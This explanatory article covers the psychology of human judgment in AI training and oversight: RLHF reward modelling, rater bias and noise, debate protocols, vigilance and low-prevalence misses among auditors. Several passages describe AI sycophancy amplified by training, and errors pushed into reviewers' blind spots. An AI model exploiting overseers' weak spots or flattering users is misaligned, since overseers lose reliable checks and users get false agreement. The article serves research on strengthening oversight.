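# Judgment and decision-making research applied to human feedback and AI oversight

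## How human judgments are used to train and check AI systems

Judgment and decision-making research is the branch of psychology that studies how people evaluate, estimate and choose, and where they err. It bears on artificial intelligence because companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots, rely on people's judgments to train and check those models. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues argue in *AI alignment is a human problem* that such judgments are critical at every stage of training, from choosing data to supervising a finished system in use, and that the psychology behind them remains "strikingly under-examined". The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, published the paper.

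Much of this work falls to raters. A rater is a person whom a developer pays or asks to score or compare model outputs.

### From one preference label to a trained model

Raters' choices enter a model mainly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) described how OpenAI used RLHF to build InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The details have changed a good deal since then, but a current textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), still teaches the same core method.

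OpenAI began with GPT-3, a model trained to predict the next word of internet text. It hired about 40 contractors who had done well on a screening test. They wrote sample answers to prompts, and the model learned to imitate those answers. Raters then compared answers the model had produced. One of the paper's example prompts is a request for five ideas for regaining enthusiasm for one's career. Suppose the model's answer A gives five concrete suggestions, while its answer B gives three and a paragraph about staying positive. A rater reads both and marks A as better, and the record of that choice is called a preference label.

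To save time, OpenAI had its raters rank between four and nine answers at once. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairwise comparisons. The comparison data covered about 33,000 prompts.

A preference label records little of what the rater thought. Lambert points out that the preferred answer only has to be better than the alternative shown, and both may be wrong. Some interfaces let raters say how strongly they prefer one answer, such as the eight-point scale Anthropic used in its early work, but training usually uses only which answer they preferred. Raters also have to guess what someone else wanted. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their raters had not written the customers' prompts and could have misread what the customers intended.

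The labels go into a reward model, which is a model trained on preference labels to predict which outputs people would prefer. It takes in a prompt and an answer and puts out a single number, the reward. A formula from the statistics of paired comparisons, the Bradley-Terry model, connects these numbers to the raters' choices. It starts from the assumption that every item has a hidden strength, and that the chance of A beating B is A's share of their combined strength. If each strength is written as $e^r$, where $r$ is the reward, Lambert shows that the chance becomes

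$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-(r_A - r_B))}$$

Suppose the reward model gives answer A a score of 2.5 and answer B a score of 1.5. The gap is 1, $\exp(-1)$ is about 0.37, and 1/1.37 is about 0.73, so the model predicts that a rater will choose A about 73% of the time. Scores of 10 and 9 would give the same prediction, because it depends only on the gap. If the scores are equal, the prediction is 50%.

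Training adjusts the reward model to make the labels in the data as probable as possible. The penalty for each label is the negative logarithm of the probability the reward model gave to the rater's choice. If A's score is 1 higher than B's, a label for A has a penalty of 0.31 and moves the scores slightly further apart. A label for B has a penalty of 1.31 and pushes the scores closer together about 2.7 times as hard. A careless label that contradicts the current scores therefore has more effect than a careful one that confirms them. Whether such errors average out over thousands of labels depends largely on whether other raters make the same mistake.

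In the last step, the language model answers a further 31,000 prompts that carry no human labels. The reward model scores each answer, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. A penalty keeps the language model from drifting too far from its earlier version, which limits how far it can exploit flaws in the reward model. The rater's verdict on the career advice now affects, through the reward model, how these new answers are scored, and no rater needs to read them.

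OpenAI's raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model to the original GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons, and they preferred even a version with 1.3 billion parameters to the 175-billion-parameter original. This evaluation, like the training, relied on raters' preferences. Ouyang and colleagues also recruited a separate group of raters who had produced no training data, and this group favoured InstructGPT at about the same rate. The paper also includes tests of truthfulness and toxicity that do not depend on overall preference. But if both groups of raters shared a taste, neither the training nor the main evaluation would have revealed it.

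The raters who produced the training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. This figure is unrelated to the 73% worked out above. If every pair of answers had a reward gap of exactly 1, two independent raters would agree on only about 61% of pairs, since both would pick A with probability 0.73² and both would pick B with probability 0.27². The paper acknowledges that the preferences came from a specific group of people, mostly the contractors and OpenAI's own researchers.

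### How the share of human labels has changed

Human labels are slow to collect and expensive. Lambert estimates that in 2026 a human preference label costs a dollar or more, sometimes over ten, while one from an AI model costs less than a cent. Developers therefore now use models to make many of the comparisons. An early and influential version of this method is Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022. A model receives a prompt, two answers and a written principle, and picks the answer that fits the principle better. Training then proceeds as in RLHF, with the model's choice in place of the rater's.

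Some tasks don't require human comparisons because a program can check the output. For example, it can check whether the final answer to a maths problem is correct, or whether every sentence in a poem begins with the letter g. Training can then use the result as the reward, which researchers call reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

According to Lambert, models have largely replaced people in writing example answers, except for some of the hardest reasoning problems. For preference labels, academic studies find that AI labels perform about as well as human ones, but the leading companies still treat their human preference data as a competitive advantage. Some research favours having people label the difficult comparisons and models label the rest. Nobody outside the companies knows what mix of human and AI data went into the latest models.

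In *Lecture 7* of a course based on the book, Lambert repeats a rule of thumb from early debates about human and AI labels, that human data is high in noise and low in bias, while AI data is the reverse. Noise is unwanted scatter in judgments of the same thing, and averaging over many labels reduces it. Bias here means systematic error, which averaging does not remove because it leans the same way across raters or occasions. The claim about AI labels is plausible, since one model labelling a million pairs will repeat its quirks throughout. The claim about people is harder to accept. Lambert warns in the chapter on preference data that the opening of an answer can have an outsized influence on the choice, and that preference data can also favour length, certain formatting and flattery. AISI's *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda, likewise lists limited attention, cognitive biases and moral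 blind spots as ways people can introduce systematic error into training. If these tendencies are common among raters, collecting more labels will not remove the error they cause.

### Where else human judgment enters

Even where a model does the comparing, people have usually decided what it should look for, and other people have to find out whether it does the job. In 2026 human judgment also enters in these places:

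- People write the standards. A rubric is a list of criteria for judging an answer, and in the common form that Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, set out, the reward is a weighted sum of the scores on each criterion. Lambert reproduces one for a request for five obscure museum artifacts. It has ten items, some of them easy to verify (exactly five artifacts) and some much less so (language that stimulates curiosity). Models now write many rubrics themselves, from instructions that people have drafted. A constitution is a broader statement of how a model should behave. Anthropic consulted outside experts on the one it published in January 2026, and its Claude models use the document to produce training data and to rank possible responses. A badly chosen sentence in such a text can affect a great many labels.

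- People check AI graders. Models that grade other models can be inconsistent, and they tend to favour their own writing. Lambert notes that automated grading still needs human judgments to anchor it.

- Experts evaluate work at the edge of what models can do. Somebody has to create the test questions and establish the right answers, and on the hardest material few people are qualified to.

- Auditors examine records of what an AI system has done. AISI expects them to face a stream of cases in which almost everything is fine, which makes it difficult to stay alert for the rare exception. They may also be reading computer code they have never seen before.

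- People approve or refuse the actions of agents, meaning models that carry out tasks on their own, such as changing software. Automated filters can do the first sorting, but AISI expects that any costly step taken on the strength of a filter will still need a person to confirm it.

People do these jobs under different conditions. A rater comparing two career tips chooses quickly and makes many such choices in a day. Someone writing a constitution has months to do it and colleagues to help. An auditor may wait a long time for one case that matters. A finding about raters may therefore not hold for auditors, or vice versa.

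### What judgment research studies

Psychologists in this field look for patterns in how judgments depart from some standard, such as a known right answer or consistency. In a typical experiment, they change something that should make no difference and record whether people's answers change. For instance, adding a third option that nobody wants can change which of the other two people choose. Researchers also study heuristics, the shortcuts people use when they lack the time or information to work a problem through, such as settling for the first option that seems good enough.

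In *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, a workshop proposal, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues argue that the same distortions affect the feedback used to train commercial AI systems. They also acknowledge that researchers have rarely applied this literature to judgments of open-ended text. Estimating a number or choosing among a few fixed options differs greatly from reading two pages of legal advice and deciding which is better, so experiments are needed to show how well the older results apply to such judgments.

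Five issues recur when people rate or oversee AI. Fatigue is a decline in attention and care that may occur over a long session of similar decisions. Anchoring is the influence of an earlier value, example or suggestion on a later judgment, which can happen when a rater sees an AI grader's score before choosing their own. Disagreement among raters can come from carelessness or vague instructions, but also from real differences in values, and a preference label alone does not show which. Expertise matters because a fluent answer about medicine or law can contain errors that a lay rater cannot detect. Persuadability is how easily an argument can change someone's judgment, whether or not the argument is sound.

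The last two become pressing as models improve. In 2022, OpenAI's raters could read a list of career tips and judge it reasonably well. By contrast, AISI gives the example of a model that writes code for judges who cannot tell from reading it whether or how it will run. Scalable oversight means methods intended to let people supervise models on tasks they cannot judge well unaided. (Bridgers, Jain and colleagues prefer "amplified oversight".) One such method gives the rater an AI assistant. Another is debate, in which two models argue for opposite answers and a human judge decides which is right.

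Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, illustrate debate with a question about where to go on holiday. One model proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge does not have to think of the passport problem or its solution, only follow the exchange and check what can be checked. Irving and Askell expected debate to amplify the judge's existing strengths and weaknesses. A judge who corrects a bias once somebody points it out would reach better answers than they could alone, while a judge who enjoys hearing their prejudices confirmed would reward the debater who confirmed them. Their intuition was that debate helps when judges are above some threshold of ability and fails when they are below it, but they had no data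 to show where that threshold lies.

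## When human error spoils a learned reward and when it averages out

A developer that doubts its raters can collect more labels, which reduces noise but not systematic error. The benefit depends on how large each kind of error is and on whether different raters' errors are correlated.

### Bias, noise and the number of raters

Suppose several people rate the same answer on a scale from 0 to 100, and suppose the answer has a true quality that they are trying to estimate. Each rating misses the truth by $b + e$. The bias $b$ is the same for everyone. The other part, $e$, varies from person to person, averages zero and has a standard deviation of $\sigma$, which is the noise. If $n$ people rate independently, their mean rating misses by $b$ plus the average of their $n$ values of $e$. That average has a variance of $\sigma^2/n$. When one squares the total error and takes its expected value,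 the cross term vanishes because $e$ averages zero, which leaves

$$\text{mean squared error} = b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

Suppose raters share a bias of 4 points and each has independent noise of 20 points. With one rater, the squared error is 16 + 400 = 416, so the typical error is the square root of that, 20.4 points. Averaging 25 raters reduces the squared error to 16 + 16 = 32 and the typical error to 5.7 points. Averaging 400 reduces them to 16 + 1 = 17 and 4.1 points. The first 24 extra raters remove almost 15 points of error, and the next 375 remove about 1.5. Adding more raters can't bring the error below the 4-point bias.

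For a single judgment, the equation reduces to bias squared plus noise squared, the form that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman gave in an interview with Nesterak, *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About 'Noise'*. Kahneman, who had studied bias for decades, had come to suspect that noise is often the larger problem. In the example, noise is the larger problem with one rater, accounting for 400 of the 416, but with 400 raters bias accounts for 16 of the 17. Developers seldom collect hundreds of labels on one pair of answers, but a reward model pools what it learns from many similar pairs, so a taste that raters share can build up in much the same way.

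Noise is also easier to detect than bias. Kahneman recommends that organisations give the same case to several people and compare their answers, which requires no knowledge of the right one. This check cannot reveal bias, because if all 400 raters score an answer 4 points too high, they agree with one another exactly as well as before. The 72.6% agreement among InstructGPT's raters therefore gives information about noise but almost none about shared error.

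### Errors that raters share

The calculation assumed that one rater's noise has nothing to do with another's. Raters who work from the same vague instructions may misjudge a particular answer together, even if they don't lean the same way on every answer. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between two raters' errors. Each $e$ then has a shared part with variance $\rho\sigma^2$ and a personal part with variance $(1-\rho)\sigma^2$, and only the personal part shrinks as the group grows:

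$$\text{mean squared error} = b^2 + \rho\sigma^2 + \frac{(1-\rho)\sigma^2}{n}$$

A correlation of 0.1 sounds mild, but it nearly doubles the error that remains in a large group:

| Raters | Typical error, independent raters | Typical error, correlation 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.4 | 20.4 |
| 25 | 5.7 | 8.4 |
| 400 | 4.1 | 7.5 |
| Unlimited | 4.0 | 7.5 |

Even with no bias, the correlated group's error could not fall below 6.3 points, because an unlimited number of such raters is only as precise as $1/\rho$, or ten, independent raters. Clemen and Winkler (1985) derived such bounds in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* and found that they "tend to be remarkably low".

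If a vendor's training causes its raters to share an error, adding another hundred raters from that vendor does little to reduce it, but adding even ten from elsewhere may help a good deal. Neither group would remove a bias common to people in general.

### What one β for everybody assumes

Preference labels are choices, so error enters them through the probability of choosing the better answer. The usual way to represent this is the Boltzmann model of choice, which adds a multiplier $\beta$, the rationality parameter, to the Bradley-Terry formula:

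$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-\beta(r_A - r_B))}$$

When the reward gap is 1, a rater with a β of 1 picks the better answer 73% of the time, as before. The figure rises to 88% at a β of 2 and falls to 62% at a β of 0.5. At a β of 0 the rater chooses at random, and a rater with a negative β tends to pick the worse answer.

Standard training sets β to 1. The choice of 1 is harmless because the prediction depends only on β times the reward gap, so doubling every reward and halving β gives the same probabilities. But using the same β for every rater and every pair is a strong assumption. It treats all departures from the reward as random noise, equally large for a specialist and a beginner, and for a spelling mistake and a subtle legal error. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) reported, from simulations and a user study, that overestimating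 people's rationality can badly damage the learned reward. Estimating β from real data for each type of feedback helped, even when people's errors were systematic.

One remedy is to give each rater a separate β. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (2026) estimates these values together with the rewards, on a scale from −1 to 1, where 1 means the rater is reliable, 0 means they label at random, and −1 means they reverse the ranking. Flipping the sign of every reward and every β fits the labels equally well, so one has to assume that most raters usually pick the better answer. A related problem is that a reward model trained on pooled labels fits an average rater who may not correspond to any actual person. *PEBS* (2026) addresses this by calibrating the rewards separately for each rater.

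Differences in how easily raters can judge each pair can do more damage. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) gives an example in which A is the best of three answers, B is second and C is last, but raters see B's advantage over C much more easily than A's advantage over either. They choose A over B 52.5% of the time, A over C 52.5% and B over C 62%. A single-β model fitted to equal numbers of these comparisons gives A a reward of about 0.27, B about 0.33 and C zero. It ranks B first, although raters prefer A to both B and C. More labels would not correct this ranking, because the example already uses the exact probabilities.

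Letting β vary freely from pair to pair doesn't solve this, because any rewards that rank the more popular answer in each pair higher can then fit the data perfectly. To find out how far apart the answers are in reward, a developer needs evidence besides the choices.

### Using other evidence to weight the labels

Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, get that evidence from a language model. The model estimates the probability $D$ that a cognitive bias lies behind a rater's choice, and a formula turns the estimate into a β for that label:

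$$\beta = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-k(\theta - D))}$$

The threshold $\theta$ sets how suspicious a label must be before it loses weight, and $k$ sets how sharply the weight falls. If $\theta$ is 0.5 and $k$ is 10, a label with a $D$ of 0.1 gets a β of 0.98, and one with a $D$ of 0.9 gets 0.02. When the two answers start with equal scores, the second label moves them about a fiftieth as far as the first.

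The estimate applies to the answer the rater chose, so raters who avoid a common mistake are not penalized because others make it. In the Linda problem, people read about an outspoken philosophy graduate concerned with discrimination and judge whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Most choose the feminist bank teller, which cannot be more probable because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. A rater who correctly chooses "bank teller" keeps nearly full weight.

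Horter and colleagues tested the method on a dataset of about 29,000 questions designed to provoke known biases. They paired each right answer with a tempting wrong one and marked the wrong one as preferred three times out of four. Before training, their model answered 42.4% of the test questions correctly. After training, it answered about 1.7% correctly with a fixed β of 1 and 67.6% with a varying β. Fixed values of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 did no better than 1, which is unsurprising because most labels still favor the wrong answer when β is uniform.

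No people supplied these labels, and every question had a known answer and a named bias. The method also depends on the language model recognising the bias. For the 21 types of bias that the model identified more than 85% of the time, accuracy was over 80 percentage points higher than with a fixed β. For the four that it identified less than 55% of the time, the gain was at most one point. Horter and colleagues acknowledge a risk of paternalism, since the method relies on a model's judgment that a person's choice did not reflect what they really wanted.

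*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) uses response times to estimate strength of preference rather than bias. People often choose faster when one option is clearly better, so a quick choice suggests a wide gap in reward. Because some people read slowly, the method compares response times only within one rater's work or some similar group. If a rater took 1.2 seconds to choose A over B and 2.3 seconds to choose C over D, training favours a larger reward gap between A and B than between C and D.

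With simulated response times, ResponseRank matched the standard method using 61% to 83% of the labels. Real response times did not help on MultiPref, a dataset of people's preferences between texts, perhaps because those raters also had to record categories and justifications. When Kaufmann and colleagues measured preference strength by agreement among four raters, the reward model's score on a separate benchmark rose by 3.0 points. Raters' own reports of whether a preference was slight or clear added 0.6 points, which could easily be chance.

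Agreement among raters helps reveal random error but not a bias they share. If a confident tone misleads all four raters, the method will treat their mistake as a strong preference, whereas a bias detector might catch it.

Both methods still assume that people compare overall rewards more or less consistently. *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (Cousins, Keswani and colleagues, 2025) instead models the shortcuts people take. For example, when deciding which patient should receive a kidney, some people count dependants only as "none" or "any", so one child matters as much as four. The model learns such a rule for each feature and then combines the results. It predicted choices at least as accurately as earlier models. Kidney cases are short lists of features, though, and it isn't obvious which features should represent two pages of legal advice.

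### How a small tilt grows during training

Bias in the labels matters more if later training exaggerates it. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out when this happens for sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear. They compare answers that endorse a false belief expressed in the user's prompt with answers that correct it. Their analysis assumes unlimited labels, so random noise has no effect.

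If raters' choices fit the Bradley-Terry model, the reward favours agreement on average exactly when the average log-odds of choosing the agreeing answer over the correcting one are positive. Agreement can therefore win most comparisons and still receive less reward on average, if raters slightly prefer most agreeing answers but strongly reject a few. Suppose the agreeing answer wins 60% of the time in nine pairs and 1% of the time in a tenth. The log-odds are about +0.41 for each of the nine pairs and about −4.6 for the tenth, so the average is negative and the reward favours correction.

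In the ideal case, the last step of RLHF multiplies each answer's original probability by $\exp(r/\lambda)$ and rescales the results to add up to one, where $r$ is the answer's reward and $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the earlier model. If agreement earns a higher reward, the trained model therefore agrees more often than the earlier one, and a weaker penalty makes the increase larger.

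Shapira and colleagues looked for such advantages in public reward models. For each prompt, they scored 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. The agreeing answers scored higher on average on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. They then had a language model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of answers grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where the reward favoured agreement and fell on the others. The experiment confirms the direction of the effect, but the researchers did not trace the reward models' preferences back to particular raters.

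Working conditions may also bias ratings systematically. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that sustained exposure to distressing material could shift many raters' choices in the same direction. Strained raters might come to favour answers that validate feelings immediately and are slow to reach practical advice.

Even a minority of strained raters could affect what a model learns. Suppose 20% of labels come from strained raters, and strain raises their chance of choosing the validating answer by 15 percentage points. The overall chance then rises by 3 points. If it rises from 50% to 53%, the reward gap grows by about 0.12. With $\lambda$ at 0.1, training multiplies the odds of the validating answer by $\exp(1.2)$, or about 3.3, so two answers that would have been equally likely instead appear 77% and 23% of the time.

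Averaging does not remove this shift, even if the raters work independently. Correlation between raters makes the shift harder to measure. If 1,000 raters are split into clusters of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each cluster, they provide about as much information as 48 independent raters.

This remains a hypothesis. The published evidence of psychological strain comes mainly from content moderation and safety labelling, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk offer no direct evidence that strain has altered preference labels. Nobody has measured the correlation among RLHF raters, so its value is illustrative, as are the other quantities. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose an audit with 200 prompts, divided equally among trauma, loneliness, neutral requests for information and borderline safety cases. If the hypothesis is right, early and heavy emotional validation will appear mainly in the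 answers about distress. A first pilot would compare three training stages of an open model, Tülu 3, mainly to check that the measurements work.

A positive result would not establish the cause, since a company may have wanted a warmer model anyway. A more direct test would be whether a rater's preference for validating answers grows with exposure to distressing content, but outsiders don't have the records needed to run it.

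### Debate with a fallible judge

Averaging is one way to cope with unreliable people, and debate is another, because the models can choose which questions to put to the human judge. Theorists of debate represent the judge as an oracle, a source that a procedure can question but cannot look inside, and that may answer the same question differently on another occasion. An ideal procedure, far too large to run in practice, would break a hard problem into a tree of smaller questions and put the ones at the tips to the oracle. Debate is meant to reach the same conclusion while asking only a few of them.

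Random errors are manageable because the question can be repeated. A systematic error recurs each time, so a sound procedure has to reach its conclusion through other questions, without knowing which answers are wrong. The theory assumes that the judge errs on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of questions drawn from some distribution $\mu$.

One protocol builds this assumption into its rules. One model, Alice, argues that a statement is true, and another, Bob, argues that it is false. Bob may replace the judge's answers to any set of questions that makes up no more than $\varepsilon$ of $\mu$. If both play perfectly, Alice can win only if some argument for the statement survives every such set of replacements.

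If $\varepsilon$ is 1%, a claim that rests on a single human judgment will usually fail because Bob can overwrite that judgment, but a claim with many separate lines of support may survive. Bob's full list of rejected questions would be too long to write down, so the protocol freezes a copy of Bob and queries it on each question as it arises. The protocol uses random samples from $\mu$ to check that the copy doesn't reject too many questions.

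The protection depends heavily on the distribution $\mu$. People may err on only 1% of the questions they ordinarily meet, but training models to win debates does not restrict them to ordinary questions. If half the questions in their debates come from that 1%, the judge will be wrong half the time and the guarantee will no longer apply.

Developers could take the debaters' own questions from the transcripts and measure how often people get them wrong, but many of these questions have no known correct answer. Teams of experts with plenty of time could provide estimates for some. Another option is to raise the assumed error rate $\varepsilon$ until debate stops being useful and then lower it a little. This would show roughly how much error debate can tolerate, but not whether people really err that rarely.

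The rule can also be too strict. The questions relevant to one narrow problem may make up less than $\varepsilon$ of the whole distribution, so Bob could overwrite all of them and defeat a true claim. Real models also won't play perfectly, and it is still unclear how much of the guarantee holds when their abilities are limited.

### Why the remaining errors may be the ones reviewers miss

In the oracle model, the judge's weak spots are fixed, and the question is whether debaters will find them. Ordinary training on human approval can move an AI model towards those weak spots without any debate or intention to deceive. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument about AI systems that carry out safety research. Reviewers penalise the mistakes they notice, so training removes those first. Unnoticed mistakes go unpenalised and may even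 earn a reward if they make the work look better.

Suppose a model makes 80 errors of a kind that reviewers catch 90% of the time and 20 of a kind that they catch 10% of the time. They find 74 of the 100 and miss 26. If training then removes each kind at the rate reviewers catch it, 8 of the first kind and 18 of the second remain. Reviewers will find only about 9 of these and miss about 17. The errors they find have fallen by almost 90%, but the errors they miss have fallen by only about a third, so anyone who judged progress by the reviewers' findings would greatly overestimate it.

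In many fields, later experiments or practical failures expose such mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues argue that safety research on very capable systems cannot count on this, because a mistaken judgment that a model is safe could lead a developer to release it. They also expect errors to be correlated. If ten papers each suggest that a model is safe but all depend on the same doubtful assumption, together they may provide little more evidence than one. The papers could share that assumption because the same model wrote them or because the human reviewers have the same blind spot.

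Dividing the work into smaller questions helps if people judge the parts better than the whole. Some parts will still require difficult judgments, such as how far an experiment on one model applies to another. Bowkis and colleagues also point out that existing oversight methods have no good way to combine answers whose errors are related. They mostly argue their case and don't measure how quickly training pushes errors into reviewers' blind spots. They suggest measuring this with tasks that an expert can check easily but a non-expert cannot, so that the expert's verdict shows what the non-expert missed.

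## Psychology experiments on fatigue, anchoring and unstable preferences

Averaging removes only the errors that differ from one rater to another, so a developer needs to know which errors people tend to share. Psychologists have studied such errors mostly in settings far from AI, where people watched dials, searched pictures, guessed quantities and chose between gambles. Some of the effects they found have held up for decades, while others nearly disappeared when many laboratories repeated the experiments together.

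### Attention during a long watch

During the Second World War, British radar observers flew long patrols over the Bay of Biscay, watching their screens for faint blips from German submarines. Although they were well trained and had every reason to try hard, they missed more blips as a watch went on. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem. In his Clock Test, a pointer moved round a blank dial in small steps, and people had to report the occasional double step. According to the National Academies' *Vigilance and Target Detection*, accuracy fell by about 10 percent in the first half hour, then more slowly over the rest of the two-hour session.

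Many later studies found the same decline, which psychologists call the vigilance decrement. It is usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it happens in the first 15. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of about 75 years of this research, reproduces curves from three laboratories in which people detected roughly 67% to 85% of signals at the start and roughly 50% to 75% at the end. Mackworth found that a half-hour break, a telephone call or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline, but urging people to pay attention had no effect.

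Researchers still disagree about what declines. People who miss more signals may have become worse at telling signals from everything else, or they may have begun to demand stronger evidence before reporting one. Signal detection theory gives each possibility its own number. Sensitivity, $d'$, measures how well a person can tell the two apart, and the criterion, $c$, measures how much evidence they require. If $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, then

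$$P(\text{hit}) = \Phi\left(\frac{d'}{2} - c\right), \qquad P(\text{false alarm}) = \Phi\left(-\frac{d'}{2} - c\right)$$

Suppose an auditor reads 1,000 records of an AI system's actions, and ten of them show something wrong:

| Auditor's state | Bad records found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh ($d'=2$, $c=0$) | 8.4 | 157 |
| Stricter criterion ($d'=2$, $c=1$) | 5.0 | 23 |
| Lower sensitivity ($d'=1$, $c=0$) | 6.9 | 305 |

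The auditor finds fewer bad records in both of the lower rows, but false alarms increase only when sensitivity falls. The stricter auditor makes 28 mistakes in total, compared with 159 for the fresh one. Becoming stricter is therefore a sensible response to a long run of harmless cases, unless a miss is much worse than a false alarm, as it usually is in safety work.

Early experiments gave conflicting answers, partly because people in these tasks raise so few false alarms that a shift in criterion is hard to tell apart from a loss of sensitivity. In 2016, Thomson and colleagues asked people to respond to the names of four-legged animals and mixed in a few lures, tempting wrong answers such as animals without four legs. When they analysed only the targets and lures, the criterion had shifted but sensitivity had not fallen. A 2021 experiment by McCarley and Yamani found evidence of a stricter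 criterion, lower sensitivity and more lapses, moments when people fail to respond. *The vigilance decrement* concludes that no single explanation covers every case.

The decline is among the most firmly established findings in psychology. Researchers have also measured it in jumping spiders, whose detection rate fell from about 57% to 40% over roughly 12 minutes. It is less clear how much the decline would carry over to reading AI outputs. Some experiments with very complex displays found little or no decline over several hours, although people missed many signals throughout.

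Most people who do monotonous checking will probably report less as they tire, but which cases they miss depends on when they see them. If every auditor reads the same file in the same order, everyone will be least attentive to the last records. Shuffling the records separately for each auditor spreads the lapses over different records, so a second reader has a better chance of catching what the first one missed.

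### Targets that rarely appear

People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, even if they are not tired. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) started this line of research with *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, in which people looked for tools in cluttered pictures somewhat like airport X-rays. They missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

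An early follow-up suggested that letting people correct their answers could prevent many misses of rare targets. In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, Fleck and Mitroff asked 20 young adults to search 1,400 pictures each for tools, and let half the participants press a key to reverse their previous answer. Without the key, misses rose from 10% when half the pictures contained a tool to 31% when 2% did. With the key, they rose only from 4% to 10%, a difference that could be chance. Fleck and Mitroff concluded that people had often seen the rare tool but had already pressed "absent" out of habit. However, each group had only ten people, and each person saw only 20 of the rarest targets. Van Wert, Wolfe and colleagues later found that people still often missed some kinds of rare target when they could correct themselves. Hasty responses are also unlikely to explain misses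 by radiologists, who spend 30 to 90 seconds on an image, or by an auditor reading a long transcript.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) provides the best summary of the evidence, combining 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's criterion shifted towards answering "absent" by an average of 1.8 standard deviations, while their sensitivity did not reliably change. The true shift may be somewhat smaller, because small studies reported more extreme results and fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons had usable data. Professional searchers did not differ detectably from novices. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* likewise cites evidence of the effect in trained radiologists, airport screeners and drivers.

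Feedback after every picture made the shift larger. Most of that feedback confirmed that there was nothing to find, which probably taught people to expect nothing. Without feedback, the opposite can happen when people sort items into categories rather than search for an object. In one series of experiments, people judged whether dots were blue or purple. As blue dots became rarer, they started to call some purple ones blue. A rater who labels answers as harmful or harmless could err in either direction, depending on whether the task feels more like searching or sorting and on what feedback the rater gets.

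People are most likely to miss very rare targets. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92% of items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. An auditor may face a similar situation if failures are uncommon and each particular kind is much rarer.

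Because the shift comes from the job rather than the person doing it, reviewers of the same stream of cases are likely to share it. Two reviewers who each miss 30% of bad cases would both miss only 9% if their misses were independent, but 30% if they missed the same ones. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* recounts seven remedies that Wolfe and colleagues had tried, including having two people search together. The only one that increased detection was inserting short bursts in which targets were common and people received feedback, and it also increased false alarms.

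### Parole decisions and the dispute over decision fatigue

A broader claim is that making decisions is itself tiring, and that tired people fall back on the easiest or safest option. The best-known evidence is *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011), which analysed 1,112 rulings that eight experienced judges made on Israeli parole boards over 50 days. Two meal breaks divided each day into three sessions. Judges granted about 65% of requests at the start of a session, but the rate fell almost to zero as the session went on and returned to about 65% after the break.

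The pattern remained when the researchers controlled for the severity of the crime, time served, previous imprisonments and whether the prisoner had a rehabilitation plan. All eight judges were more likely to rule for a prisoner at the beginning of a session than at the end. Danziger and colleagues suggested that judges became mentally depleted and chose the status quo, which was to keep the prisoner in prison. Refusals seemed to be easier, since they took 5.2 minutes on average, compared with 7.4 for approvals, and their written verdicts were about half as long.

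This interpretation holds only if weaker cases did not come later. The researchers reported that the order depended almost entirely on when each prisoner's lawyer arrived. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard (2011), in *Overlooked factors in the analysis of parole decisions*, examined the original data and another 227 decisions, and interviewed lawyers, a parole judge and prison and court staff. They concluded that the order was not random and that several features of it contributed to the decline. For example, prisoners with lawyers were more likely to appear soon after a break. If lawyers improve prisoners' chances, this order would make success rates fall during a session even if the judge never tired.

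Another objection is that approvals take longer than refusals, so a judge who wants to stop at a certain time may avoid starting a case that looks likely to be long. The last cases in a session would then mostly be quick refusals. Danziger and colleagues reply that judges knew nothing about a case until the prisoner came in.

Two of the original researchers revisited the question with new data. In *Early Release via Parole and Recidivism*, Meier, Levav and colleagues (2025) collected 804 rulings from the same setting and found that the approval rate fell from about 60% to about 30% during a session, a large drop but much smaller than the original one. The drop remained when they compared only prisoners with lawyers or only those without, and they found little sign that judges were aiming for a fixed session length. The two studies' results are harder to compare because they handled postponements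 differently. Danziger and colleagues counted requests put off for later review as refusals, and these made up almost half of all refusals. Meier and colleagues excluded 779 cases that judges had postponed for administrative reasons.

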